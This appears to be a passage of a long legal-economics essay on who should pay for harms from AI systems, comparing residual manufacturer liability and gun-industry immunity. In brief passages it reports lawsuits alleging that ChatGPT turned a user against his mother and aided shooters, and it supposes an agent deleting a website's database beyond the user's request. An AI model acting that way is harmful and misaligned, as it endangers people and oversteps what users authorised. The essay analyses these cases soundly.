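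The records may also disappear. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing unless the law required it. If the bakery noticed the deletion only at tax time, the log might be gone and the developer might have replaced the model.

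In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe how a company can insist that claimants justify their request for evidence when they need that evidence to do so. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings the researchers examined over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence.

In one of these cases, a California court relied on studies and testimony that came largely from the program's developer. A New Jersey court later allowed access to the code, partly because an audit of a similar program had found a hidden design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had that program's code only because another court had ordered its release. The 21 refusals are a reason for concern, but courts might rule differently in a suit over an AI agent, because TrueAllele is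 not one and the company being sued might face different rules.

If victims cannot get the evidence, a careless developer expects to pay less, as in the earlier two-firm example, where the developer skips its training because the court would notice only one time in three. The developer's evidence may be especially hard to get if the bakery sues only the deployer, since courts give companies outside a lawsuit more protection from having to hand over evidence. But Cen and colleagues found that when courts did compel disclosure, clear flaws often led to settlements.

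They suggest that courts accept substitutes for the most sensitive material. A claimant who cannot inspect a model's internal workings might learn as much by querying it many times and examining user logs. Yao would also let courts draw an adverse inference from missing or incomplete logs, which means assuming that the missing evidence was unfavorable to the company that controlled the logging. This would give deployers a reason to pay for good records before anything went wrong.

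### Whether evidence discourages firms from looking for hazards

An adverse inference works less well for tests that a firm never ran, because no record has gone missing. A firm may prefer not to know how high a risk is, since mock jurors in the experiments on mental states gave higher negligence ratings if they heard that the defendant had thought the risk was high.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hazard that would cause $100,000 of expected harm (the figures are invented). A $5,000 test would reveal the hazard, and an $80,000 repair would remove it. Testing is worthwhile for society because the test and any repair cost $45,000 on average, while the expected harm without testing is $50,000.

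Suppose that under negligence, a court would hold the developer liable after 30% of accidents if the developer had never tested for the hazard, but after 90% if it had found the hazard and done nothing. Without the test, the developer expects to pay $15,000 in damages. If it tests and finds the hazard, it will make the repair to avoid $90,000 in expected damages, so testing costs an average of $45,000, including any repair. The developer therefore doesn't test. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $50,000 in damages without the test, so it would test.

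A court could reduce the problem by treating the failure to test as negligence. In this example, testing would be worth its cost only if the court held a developer that skipped it liable after more than 90% of accidents. A rate that high is more plausible when the developer skipped a standard test that every competitor runs than when it skipped research into a hazard that nobody has looked for.

AI companies look for hazards and sometimes publish what they find, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. But Ezell and colleagues think developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders. Readers also cannot tell from published reports how many tests a company decided not to run.

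## Who should pay when the user causes the harm and cannot cover it?

Even a court that apportions fault perfectly cannot collect from a user who has no money. Fortune (2025) describes a lawsuit over a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The suit claims that the chatbot turned him against his mother, who had never used it. In February 2026, another ChatGPT user, aged 18, opened fire at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive in April, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports another thirty complaints in September. Few individuals could pay for harm on this scale, so victims have reason to seek compensation from the developer.

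### When the user has little to lose

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this affects care. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm exactly like one that causes $30,000, because either would take everything they own. Let w be the person's assets, L the harm and p(x) the chance of an accident. Under strict liability, someone who does not mind risk chooses care x to minimize

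x + p(x)w

instead of x + p(x)L. They stop taking care once another dollar's worth would save less than a dollar of their own money, however much harm it would prevent. They also do too much of the risky activity, because they weigh its benefits against only part of the harm.

Negligence again encourages care better than strict liability, as it did for a firm that expected to pay only part of the harm. Shavell proves that some people who would be careless under strict liability take proper care under negligence, but neither rule gets proper care from people with very little money.

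A later reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can produce more care if precautions require money rather than effort. A strictly liable person who causes harm they can't fully cover loses whatever they have left, so part of the money they spent on precautions would have gone to the victim anyway. This effect is probably small when accidents are rare.

People with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise bear. A law could require users to carry insurance, as most American states require of drivers, and their premiums would then pay for the average harm they cause. But a fully insured user has no reason to be careful if the insurer cannot see how careful they are, so they could take less care than they would without insurance. An insurer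 could probably check whether a firm using AI agents keeps backups, but not whether its employees read an agent's plans before approving them.

Shavell also suggested extending liability to someone else who has assets at stake and some control over the person causing the harm. The manufacturer of a dangerous product has the assets but often lacks that control.

### Making the manufacturer pay the rest

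Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, modeled a dangerous product in a perfectly competitive market. Guns were a leading example, since many plaintiffs were then suing gun makers over shootings. The model has four main quantities:

- x is the manufacturer's spending on the safety of each unit, such as a gun lock.
- y is the user's care.
- d is the harm to a third party if something goes wrong.
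- w is the user's assets.

The chance that a unit causes harm, π(x, y), falls as either precaution rises. Manufacturers can always pay, and users can see how safe a product is before they buy it. Leaving out other production costs, each unit costs society

x + y + π(x, y)d.

If users can pay for any harm, liability on users alone is efficient. Users bear y and the expected damages directly and pay for x through the price, and these three costs make up the entire social cost. Users therefore take the right amount of care, pay for every safety feature worth having, and buy the product only if it is worth its full cost to them.

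This fails when the user's wealth, w, is less than the harm, d. In an invented example, a product has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm, and its user has $50,000. A $20 safety feature would halve the risk, preventing $50 of expected harm.

| | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the feature | $0 | $20 |
| Expected damages the user pays | $5 | $2.50 |
| Expected harm beyond the user's assets | $95 | $47.50 |
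| User's total cost if victims bear the excess | $5 | $22.50 |
| User's total cost if the manufacturer owes the excess | $100 | $70 |

If only the user is liable, the feature saves the user $2.50. Nobody will pay $20 for that, so manufacturers leave it out. Under residual manufacturer liability, the user pays first and the manufacturer pays whatever the user cannot, which here is $950,000. Manufacturers add the expected cost of this liability to the price. A product without the feature now costs its user $30 more overall than one with it, so manufacturers add the feature to keep their customers.

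The higher price also discourages purchases that do more harm than good. Someone who values the product at $40 more than its production cost would buy it under user-only liability, even though it causes $100 of expected harm. With the extra $70 in the price, they would not buy it.

Hay and Spier prove that if all users have the same limited assets and the same tendency to cause harm, no other strict rule does better. The strict rules they compare divide the damages without regard to anyone's care, so all of them are forms of advance allocation. Users still take too little care. Suppose that, with the feature installed, a user could halve the remaining risk by being more careful. That would prevent $25 of expected harm but save the user only $1.25, so the user will do it only if it takes almost no effort. If the manufacturer paid from the first dollar, the user would have no financial reason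 to be more careful.

Joint and several liability can also make a company cover the share of a user who cannot pay, but only after a court has found the company itself liable. Residual manufacturer liability requires no finding of fault, which would be a large change for AI. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that under current negligence law, a developer that did the standard training and testing is unlikely to be liable if someone gets around its model's safeguards to run a huge scam.

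The assumption that users can see how safe a product is matters a lot for AI. If users could not tell whether the $20 feature was there, manufacturers would leave it out even when users were wealthy enough to pay for the harm, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model of a doctor and a diagnostic system. Residual manufacturer liability does not solve this problem, because a wealthy user can pay in full and the manufacturer then owes nothing.

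### One price for harmless and harmful users

Residual manufacturer liability can work poorly when some users are much more dangerous than others. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Suppose 99% of potential buyers would harm nobody and value the product at $12.99, while the other 1% would each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. None of the buyers can pay damages, and the manufacturer cannot tell the two groups apart.

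When only users are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. This is efficient because even the harmful buyers gain a cent more than they cost society. Under residual manufacturer liability, the price would have to rise to $13 to cover the $3 of harm that the average buyer causes. The harmless buyers value the product at one cent less than that, so they stop buying. Only the harmful buyers remain, and the price rises to $310. For every 100 potential buyers, the net benefit to society falls from about $296 to one cent.

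The price in this example reflects the average harm, but the efficient price reflects the harm done by the buyers who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. An earlier draft, Hay and Spier (2003), considers criminals who would pay more for guns than law-abiding buyers would. The law-abiding buyers would then subsidize the criminals and be the first to stop buying. If the harmful buyers are instead the more price-sensitive group, the price is too low, but residual manufacturer liability still does better than liability on users alone.

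The market for a general-purpose AI model could resemble the gun market in this respect. A fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars probably cares less about the price of a subscription than a student does. Suppose a developer has a million subscribers, and each year 100 of them each cause $1 million of harm that they cannot pay for. If the developer had to pay instead and spread the cost evenly, each subscription would rise by $100 a year, enough to drive away many casual users. If only five subscribers caused such harm, the increase would be $5, and few people would leave.

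But Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers cannot tell buyers apart or control what they do after the sale. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do both to some extent. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account over discussions of gun violence eight months before the attack but did not alert the authorities, although some safety staff urged it to. A developer that had to pay what users could not might restrict risky capabilities to verified customers or investigate suspicious accounts more thoroughly instead of charging everyone more. This would reduce the price distortion, but it would mean examining the conversations of many innocent people.

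### Users who can pay and users who cannot

Differences in wealth cause another distortion. In an example from the 2003 draft, each unit of a product causes $4 of expected harm, and half of the users can pay for that harm while the other half have nothing. Under residual manufacturer liability, the manufacturer expects to owe $2 per unit and adds that to the price. A solvent user pays the extra $2 and still faces $4 in expected damages, for a total of $6. A solvent user who values the product at $5 therefore won't buy it, although society would gain if they did.

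Manufacturers would try to win solvent users back with a safer version at a higher price. Only solvent users value the added safety, because only they pay for their own accidents. The safer version has to cost at least as much as the ordinary one, or insolvent users would buy it too.

Suppose that in the example with the $20 feature, some users could pay the full $1 million and others could pay nothing. The ordinary version would include the $20 feature and a $50 charge for expected liability. The version for solvent users would then have to contain $70 worth of safety features, even if the last $50 worth prevented almost no harm. Hay and Spier find that residual manufacturer liability is still the better rule if enough users are insolvent.

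For AI, this might mean a bank buying a heavily monitored model that refuses many harmless requests, just to avoid sharing the cost of other people's misuse. Developers could probably avoid this by offering a lower price to business customers who provide proof of insurance or an indemnity, though individual subscribers would be harder to sort this way.

Taxes and compulsory insurance for users could also raise the price of a dangerous product, but neither alone would give a manufacturer a reason to add the feature. A court could correct an excessive price by making the manufacturer pay only a fraction of the shortfall. But the court would need to know how price-sensitive each group of users was, and the lower damages would weaken the incentive to make the product safer. In the $50,000 user's case, manufacturers would leave out the feature if they owed less than about 37% of the shortfall.

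### From guns to AI

*Liability regimes for AI* (Erdil 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, also starts with the gun case. After a shooting, the law could hold the shooter, the shop or the gun's manufacturer liable. By Coase's reasoning, the choice would matter little if everyone could bargain and pay. A liable shop could require its customers to carry insurance, and insurers would charge dangerous customers more or turn them away. Holding the shooter liable doesn't have the same effect, because most shooters own far less than they would owe in damages. Requiring gun buyers to carry insurance would not help if the shooter stole the gun, and a shop that isn't liable has no reason to guard its guns more carefully than other stores guard laptops.

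Erdil concludes that if a technology can do enormous harm, liability should fall on the party most likely to be able to pay damages, usually the largest company involved. If the harms are small, it should fall on whoever can most easily prevent them, usually the user. Disagreements about AI liability would then mostly reflect how dangerous people think AI is. Erdil accepts that the rule for large harms would favor big companies over small ones, and that even a big company could not pay for the worst disasters, which need other remedies.

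The harm's size relative to what the user owns matters more here than its absolute size. A loss of $1 million is small in debates about AI risk, but it is twenty times what the user in the example has. Erdil would also place the whole liability on the company and rely on contracts to pass the cost back to dangerous users, but a developer has no contract with someone who uses a stolen account. Wentworth, in *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, another forum post and its discussion, comes closer to Hay and Spier. People who deliberately cause small harms would pay for them, and the seller would cover harm far beyond the culprit's net worth.

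Several of Erdil's readers objected that liability would charge companies for harms without crediting them for benefits to others. For example, gun makers would pay for shootings but receive nothing for crimes that armed citizens deter, so guns would become too expensive. Erdil answered that governments could estimate such benefits and reward them, for example by paying people who stop crimes. A critic replied that people would game the rewards and that the benefits are too hard to measure. Another reader expected many of AI's effects, such as its influence on elections, to be just as hard to price.

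A commenter on Wentworth's post argued similarly, but more generally, that liability will shut down a worthwhile product whenever the harm exceeds the seller's share of the benefit. This is too strong when the rest of the benefit goes to users, because the seller can raise the price to cover the harm. If a $20 subscription is worth $200 to its user and causes $50 of harm, the developer can charge $70 and the user still gains. The objection is stronger when the benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer, such as patients helped by a medical discovery that someone made with the model.

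Another commenter on that post distinguished mistakes from malice. A design change can often prevent a common mistake cheaply, but a malicious user will look for a way around it. If the $20 feature lowered the risk by a tenth instead of half, it would prevent only $10 of harm. The manufacturer would leave it out and add $95 to the price, so liability would reduce the number of users without making the product safer. Developers' spending on preventing misuse would therefore depend on how well their safeguards work against people trying to defeat them.

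### Open models and long chains of suppliers

Residual manufacturer liability works by raising prices and improving designs, but a developer that gives its model away has no price to raise. One of Erdil's readers inferred that open-source development would survive only where products cause little harm to third parties. The developer also loses control of a model once people download it, because they can copy and modify it where the developer can neither see nor influence them (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). A liable developer would have to build in safeguards that are hard to remove, or not release the model.

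Exempting open models would leave a large gap in the rule. The same work reports that in OpenAI's tests before the August 2025 release of its open model gpt-oss-120b, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. Wentworth suggested that unpaid open-source projects could operate through limited liability companies. That would protect the programmers, but a company with no assets, like the user, could not cover the harm.

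It is also unclear how far up the chain of suppliers liability should go. Hay and Spier mention the bomber who destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with fertilizer, diesel fuel and a rented truck, each from a different company. In similar cases, an AI company may now be one of the suppliers. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, relatives of a victim say that ChatGPT told the alleged shooter about weapons and when to strike, according to TVP World's *OpenAI sued over alleged ChatGPT role in shooting*. OpenAI says that the information was public and that the chatbot did not encourage anything illegal. If the shooter cannot pay, Hay and Spier's model does not show how to divide the shortfall between OpenAI and the makers of the gun and ammunition, though federal law largely shields the gun industry.

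Dividing the shortfall equally could bring back the problem with fixed shares. Suppose three companies each owe a third of the shortfall in the earlier example. The $20 feature would then save the company that could install it about $16 and the user $2.50. Together that is less than the feature costs, so the company would leave it out.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault. One of Logue's reasons is that consumers are "systematically undeterrable", partly because of cognitive biases. If that is right, making users pay first would do little to deter them, even when they can afford it.

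*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes the opposite: a safe harbour that would protect developers from tort claims over misuse by users. One variant would protect them only when the harm is below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. A $1 million harm caused by a user with $50,000 is far below that threshold. Liability would then give the developer no reason to add the $20 feature, although the conditions for getting the protection might require it.

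## What has legal immunity done to safety investment by gun manufacturers?

A safe harbour for misuse by users would put AI developers in roughly the position that American gun makers have held since October 2005, when the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act became law. The Act blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. It is a form of advance allocation, because it settles before any shooting that the manufacturer will usually owe nothing. The shooter remains liable, but few shooters can pay, so victims bear most of the loss. The Act has exceptions that depend on what the manufacturer or dealer did, and lawyers have argued about them for twenty years.

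### The lawsuits that came first

Chicago sued a group of gun makers and dealers in 1998, and other cities brought similar suits. The cities argued that the companies knew criminals were getting their guns and could have designed and sold them more carefully. Joseph Ganim, the mayor of Bridgeport, Connecticut, described his city's suit as "creating law with litigation", because he thought the industry's lobbying had kept legislatures from acting.

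Most of the suits by cities and victims failed. For example, in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe victims of criminals with illegally obtained handguns a duty of care in marketing and distributing their guns. But gun makers had to pay their lawyers even when they won, and that cost gave the cities some leverage over Smith & Wesson, then the country's largest gun maker.

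The federal government added to the pressure when President Clinton said his administration could support a class action by the nation's 3,200 public housing authorities, according to the Treasury Department. On March 17, 2000, the company agreed to put locks and other child-safety devices on all its guns and to build "smart gun" technology, which lets only an authorized person fire, into every newly designed handgun, according to HUD (2000), the federal housing department. HUD also described a plan for manufacturers to test-fire each gun before sale and record an image of the casing, if the technology was available, so that police could trace a gun from casings at a crime scene. In return, plaintiffs dropped the company from about 15 of 29 suits, by the count of Hausman, a trade columnist who opposed the litigation.

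Smith & Wesson's agreement with the government is the clearest case of litigation leading a gun maker to promise safety features, but the company may have conceded less than the announcement suggested. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) reports that within a month the company published its own interpretation, under which the agreement mostly described what the company was already doing. The center is a gun-control group that considered the deal a sham. The smart-gun promise probably involved the most new spending.

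The chief lobbyist of the National Rifle Association called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest", and a boycott by angry gun owners nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*. Twenty-eight cities and counties had agreed to favor makers of safer guns in their purchases, but this evidently did not make up for the lost customers. In May 2001 the company's owner sold it to Saf-T-Hammer, an Arizona firm. The Bush administration abandoned the agreement, according to a later update to NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), so the federal government no longer held the company to its promises.

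The episode is weak evidence of what ordinary liability would do. Kopel (2000), another opponent of the litigation, reports in *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I* that Smith & Wesson said it would have gone out of business if it had not stopped the suits. A firm in that position will accept almost any terms that cost less than its legal fees, whether or not the safety features are worth their price. Smith & Wesson also settled alone, so angry customers could switch to competitors that had promised nothing. They would have had fewer alternatives if damages had applied to every gun maker.

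### What the Act bars and what it still allows

The Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, bars civil suits against gun makers, dealers and their trade associations over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun or ammunition. It covers suits for money and suits for a court order to change a company's practices, and it required courts to dismiss suits already under way. Three of its six exceptions are less important. They cover broken contracts and warranties, enforcement by the Attorney General, and suits against a person convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that someone would use it in a crime. Most of the litigation concerns the other three, which cover negligent entrustment, violations of sales laws and defective designs.

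Negligent entrustment means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers from the legal arm of a gun-control group, describes how in 2012 a mother phoned a Missouri gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father with it. Missouri's Supreme Court let the mother's suit proceed, and the shop settled for $2.2 million. However, this exception covers only sellers, which the Act defines as importers, dealers and sellers of ammunition, so it does not cover a manufacturer that ships its guns to a distributor.

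A manufacturer or seller can also be liable if it knowingly violated a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. The usual example is a straw purchase, in which one person buys a gun for another who could not pass the background check. In 2015, two wounded police officers in Wisconsin won about $6 million from a dealer over such a sale, then settled for $1 million. Once a plaintiff has shown a violation, most courts also let related negligence claims proceed, according to Everytown Law. Without a violation, carelessness is usually not enough to make a manufacturer liable, so it can skip a cheap precaution that no statute requires and owe nothing for the crimes the precaution would have prevented.

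The design-defect exception covers guns that injure people during intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Owners of Sig Sauer's P320 pistol, for example, are suing because they say it fires without anyone pulling the trigger. Enrique Chavez, a Los Angeles police officer, sued Glock after his three-year-old son found a pistol in the car and shot him in the back, leaving him paraplegic. He argued that a grip safety or a heavier trigger would have prevented the shooting. An appeals court revived the suit in 2012, and the two sides settled.

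But if a deliberate criminal act caused the gun to fire, the Act treats that act as the sole cause. In a Pennsylvania case, a teenager believed a pistol could not fire because its magazine was out, pointed it at a friend and killed him. Some pistols have a safety device for exactly this mistake, and the victim's parents sued the manufacturer for leaving it out. The appeals judge read the Act as barring their claim, because the teenager's conduct was also a crime. (She then held the Act itself unconstitutional, a conclusion other appeals courts had rejected.)

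The Act should therefore weaken the incentive for some safety features much more than for others. Suppose a smart-gun lock costs $20 per gun and prevents $10 of expected harm from accidents and $40 from crimes with stolen guns (invented figures). Society would gain $30 per gun from the lock. But a manufacturer that is liable only for accidents would save just $10 in expected liability, so it would leave the lock out unless buyers would pay the other $10. It would still add a $5 device that prevented only the accidents.

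### Advertising and the supervision of dealers

The largest payment on a gun maker's behalf under these exceptions came from a suit over advertising. In 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle made by Remington. Families of nine victims sued in *Soto v. Bushmaster*, citing advertisements that showed soldiers carrying the company's rifles and one that told buyers to consider their "man card reissued". A trial judge dismissed the case under the Act in 2016. In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court revived it, holding that the state's unfair trade practices law could count as a statute applicable to marketing. The families settled for $73 million in 2022.

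The successful claim against Remington probably did little for the safety of guns themselves. It concerned how the company promoted its rifle, so other manufacturers could reduce their legal exposure by changing their advertisements without changing their designs. Remington had gone out of business and four insurance companies paid, so the cost would have reached other gun makers mainly through their premiums. Everytown Law reports that many manufacturers still use military imagery.

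The government of Mexico had a broader aim when it sued seven American manufacturers, arguing that they had aided and abetted illegal sales to drug cartels by supplying dealers they knew to be breaking the law. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. Kagan accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers routinely broke the law, and that they plausibly could have done more to identify and cut off those dealers. But this was not aiding and abetting, which would have required the manufacturers to take part in the crimes and want them to succeed.

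Kagan contrasted the case with one from 1943, in which a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy offered discounts on his largest orders, even though the authorities had warned it that it was supplying lawbreaking doctors. The gun makers, by comparison, sold to independent distributors on the same terms as everyone else. Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not developed serial numbers that criminals could not remove, but Kagan replied that federal law did not require this.

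The ruling leaves manufacturers with little legal reason to supervise dealers, and perhaps some reason not to investigate them. One weakness in Mexico's case was that it had not shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. A company that investigated its dealers and kept supplying the worst ones would have produced that evidence, although Kagan doubted that even this would be enough. Supervision might be cheap, because a small share of dealers sells the vast majority of the guns police recover at crime scenes, according to data Everytown Law cites from another gun-control group.

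### State laws since 2021

Congress made an exception to the immunity for violations of sales laws, including state ones, and ten states have now used it by passing laws that gun companies can be sued for violating. New York passed the first in 2021, requiring "reasonable controls and procedures" against theft, trafficking and straw purchases. Several of the later laws also require manufacturers to check that their dealers take such precautions, a kind of supervision that the manufacturers in the Mexico case did not have to provide.

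The industry's trade association argued that the federal Act overrode New York's law. A federal appeals court disagreed in July 2025, though one judge, Dennis Jacobs, called the law an attempt to "end-run" the Act and joined the result only because an earlier decision bound him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (Stemple, 2026, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to New York Law Allowing Suits Against Gun Industry*). This leaves New York's law in force but does not decide whether every use of it is valid. Challenges in other states have mostly failed too, often because judges thought the association had sued too early. But in 2024 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked a ban on selling or marketing "abnormally dangerous" gun products.

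Some suits under these laws concern design. Chicago sued Glock over pistols that criminals can easily convert into machine guns, and an Illinois judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2025. A New Jersey court ruled similarly in a suit by that state. If the plaintiffs win, gun makers will have a reason to spend money on making pistols harder to convert. The federal Act had seemed to remove that reason.

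The word "reasonable" brings these laws close to negligence, so the states have partly replaced an advance allocation with judgment afterward.

The limits of the immunity are still changing. *Shooting Victims Revive Deceptive Ad Claims Against Gun Makers* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit over a Washington shooting, which accuses gun makers of marketing rifles to adolescents attracted to violence. The Supreme Court declined in December to halt litigation over the same shooting, according to *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight* (Edwards, 2026). *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA* (Knighton, 2026) reports an October ruling that the Act does not cover magazines. A discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026) would extend the immunity to magazines and other accessories,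 override the state laws and end pending suits. Gun makers have therefore had less certainty than assigning fault in advance is supposed to provide.

### Why the effect on safety is hard to measure

These cases cannot show how much safety investment the Act prevented. Court records show what plaintiffs could win, but not what manufacturers would have spent under a different law. A few settlements did change how companies operate. Survivors of a 2018 school shooting in Santa Fe, Texas, sued the online store Luckygunner, alleging that it had sold the 17-year-old gunman more than 150 rounds without checking his age. The 2023 settlement required the store to maintain an age-verification system. This is a real precaution, but it applies to one retailer and does not involve gun design.

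Isolating the Act's effect would be hard for several reasons. First, gun makers were already winning most of their cases before 2005. If they already expected to pay for only a small part of the harm, they would have left out many worthwhile safety features even without the Act, as the manufacturers did in the earlier example of the $20 feature.

The Act may still have done harm. Tobacco companies also won in court for decades before they agreed in 1998 to pay states billions of dollars, and gun makers might have feared the same outcome. The Act may mostly have removed the chance that courts would become less favorable to gun makers.

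The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of consumer products such as toasters and toys, but it has no authority over firearms. Researchers therefore can't compare federally ordered gun recalls before and after 2005. The exemption also makes liability more important for guns than for most products, because a manufacturer that is shielded from lawsuits may face no other federal pressure to improve a design.

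Buyers affect safety spending too. After the Smith & Wesson boycott, a manufacturer might have avoided smart-gun technology even if it expected to pay damages for every shooting, because lost sales could have cost more. A decline in smart-gun research after 2005 would therefore be hard to attribute to the Act.

Another problem is that the Act protected every manufacturer in every state on the same day, so there is no unprotected group for comparison. The aircraft liability reform of 1994, by contrast, protected makers only for older planes. The gun Act also required dealers to supply a lock or other safety device with almost every handgun. An increase in the use of locks after 2005 could therefore have come from this requirement, even if immunity alone would have reduced it.

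The best available test might be to compare different kinds of safety feature. Manufacturers can still be liable for many accidents but rarely for crimes committed with their guns. If immunity affects safety investment, they should have invested relatively less after 2005 in features that stop criminals than in features that stop accidental firing. The test would be imperfect because some features do both and buyers may care more about accidents.

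### The arguments for and against immunity

Defenders of the Act argue that a company that sells a lawful product should not be liable for someone else's crime. Mark Oliva, a spokesman for the industry's trade association, told the Miami Herald that suing gun makers is like holding Anheuser-Busch and Ford responsible for drunk driving. The comparison has some force, since neither company can stop a customer from driving drunk. But Ford has to meet federal safety standards, and crash victims can sue it over a design that made their injuries worse. Gun makers have no equivalent federal design standards and more protection from suits.

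A better argument for immunity is that legal costs can ruin a company even if it would eventually win the suits, as Smith & Wesson feared. The trade association told the Supreme Court that state laws threaten "crushing liability". If manufacturers raised prices to cover the cost, lawful buyers would pay most of it, as in Hay and Spier's model. Narrower remedies for weak suits, such as making losing plaintiffs pay the defendant's legal fees, would also deter some good claims from people with little money.

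Some defenders also think courts should not make gun policy. In the Mexico case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that Congress wanted legislatures rather than judges to decide which duties gun companies have. This view is reasonable if legislatures act. If they neither regulate a precaution nor allow suits over it, a manufacturer has only its customers and its reputation to consider.

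Everytown Law, a critic of the Act that brings suits against the gun industry, argues that such suits push the industry to reform careless practices, and that the Act has discouraged litigation and ended some deserving cases. Its claim about incentives is a prediction, and the settlements only partly support it.

The critics' point about disclosure is easier to establish. Defendants usually invoke the Act at the start of a case, before the plaintiff has obtained any internal documents. If the judge agrees, the public may never learn what the company knew about a danger or what a safer design would have cost. As part of the Sandy Hook settlement, Remington agreed to release internal documents about its marketing, and the tobacco settlement also exposed companies' files. Such evidence can help regulators and insurers even when the plaintiffs receive nothing.

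### How far the comparison extends to AI

The case for immunity is weaker for an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers than for a gun maker. The developer can refuse a dangerous request, change the model for all of its users at once, or ban a user's account, as OpenAI could with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A gun maker has no contact with the people who use its guns, and it cannot alter or switch off a gun it has already sold.

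Immunity could therefore do more damage to safety investment in hosted AI than in guns, because an AI developer can take more precautions than a gun manufacturer can. Monitoring costs money for as long as the service operates, and honest customers gain little when the developer catches dishonest ones. Customer demand does encourage some other precautions. An accounting firm will pay for an agent that asks before deleting files, whereas many gun buyers punished Smith & Wesson for promising safety features.

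The reasoning in the Mexico case might already give AI developers some protection. Kagan relied on a 2023 decision that social-media companies had not aided terrorists merely by letting them use the same services as everyone else. A developer could say the same about a fraudster who uses its chatbot. But the developer's model also writes the answer the fraudster uses, which a court might consider more active than hosting a post. The argument also doesn't help much against a claim of ordinary negligence, which does not require the developer to have wanted the crime to succeed. The federal Act that bars most such claims against gun makers does not cover AI.

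Open-weight models are closer to guns, since their developers cannot monitor, update or withdraw them after release. In some ways these developers have less control than a gun maker, because a licensed dealer has to run a background check on each buyer, while anyone can copy a model for almost nothing. The suits against Glock suggest a closer parallel, since users can remove a model's safeguards much as criminals convert a pistol. A law requiring reasonable precautions against such changes would give developers a reason to invest in safeguards that survive modification.

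Open-weight developers cannot control what happens after they release a model, but they can take precautions beforehand, and immunity would remove a financial reason to do so. A stronger argument for protecting them than their lack of control is that liability might stop them from releasing useful models at all.

An immunity modeled on the gun Act would not cover every harm from AI. The employee who told the filing agent to clean up the bakery's folder committed no crime, so the bakery could still sue over a defective design. The case is harder when a user's minor offense leads an agent to do something much worse. Suppose a user tells an agent to copy data from a website without permission, which is illegal, and the agent also deletes the website's database, though the user never asked for or wanted that. If the AI law treated the user's crime as the sole cause, as the gun Act does when a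 criminal act causes a gun to fire, the developer would owe nothing for the deletion. It would then have less reason to train its agents not to go beyond what users ask.

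## How did responsibility for defective products shift between makers and buyers?

Congress protected gun makers by statute. Nineteenth-century courts gave most other manufacturers similar protection by usually letting only a manufacturer's direct customers sue it. American courts gradually dropped that limit and then held manufacturers liable even when they had not been careless. Later, the courts partly returned to requiring fault, especially for badly designed products. Each change affected who paid for an accident and how well anyone could predict who would pay.

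### When only a customer could sue

The best-known statement of the old rule is an English case, *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply mail coaches and keep them in repair. Another contractor provided the horses and hired Winterbottom as a driver. A coach with a hidden defect broke down and left Winterbottom lame for life, but he lost his suit because he had no contract with Wright. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, feared that if Winterbottom won, every passenger and even passers-by could sue over an overturned coach.

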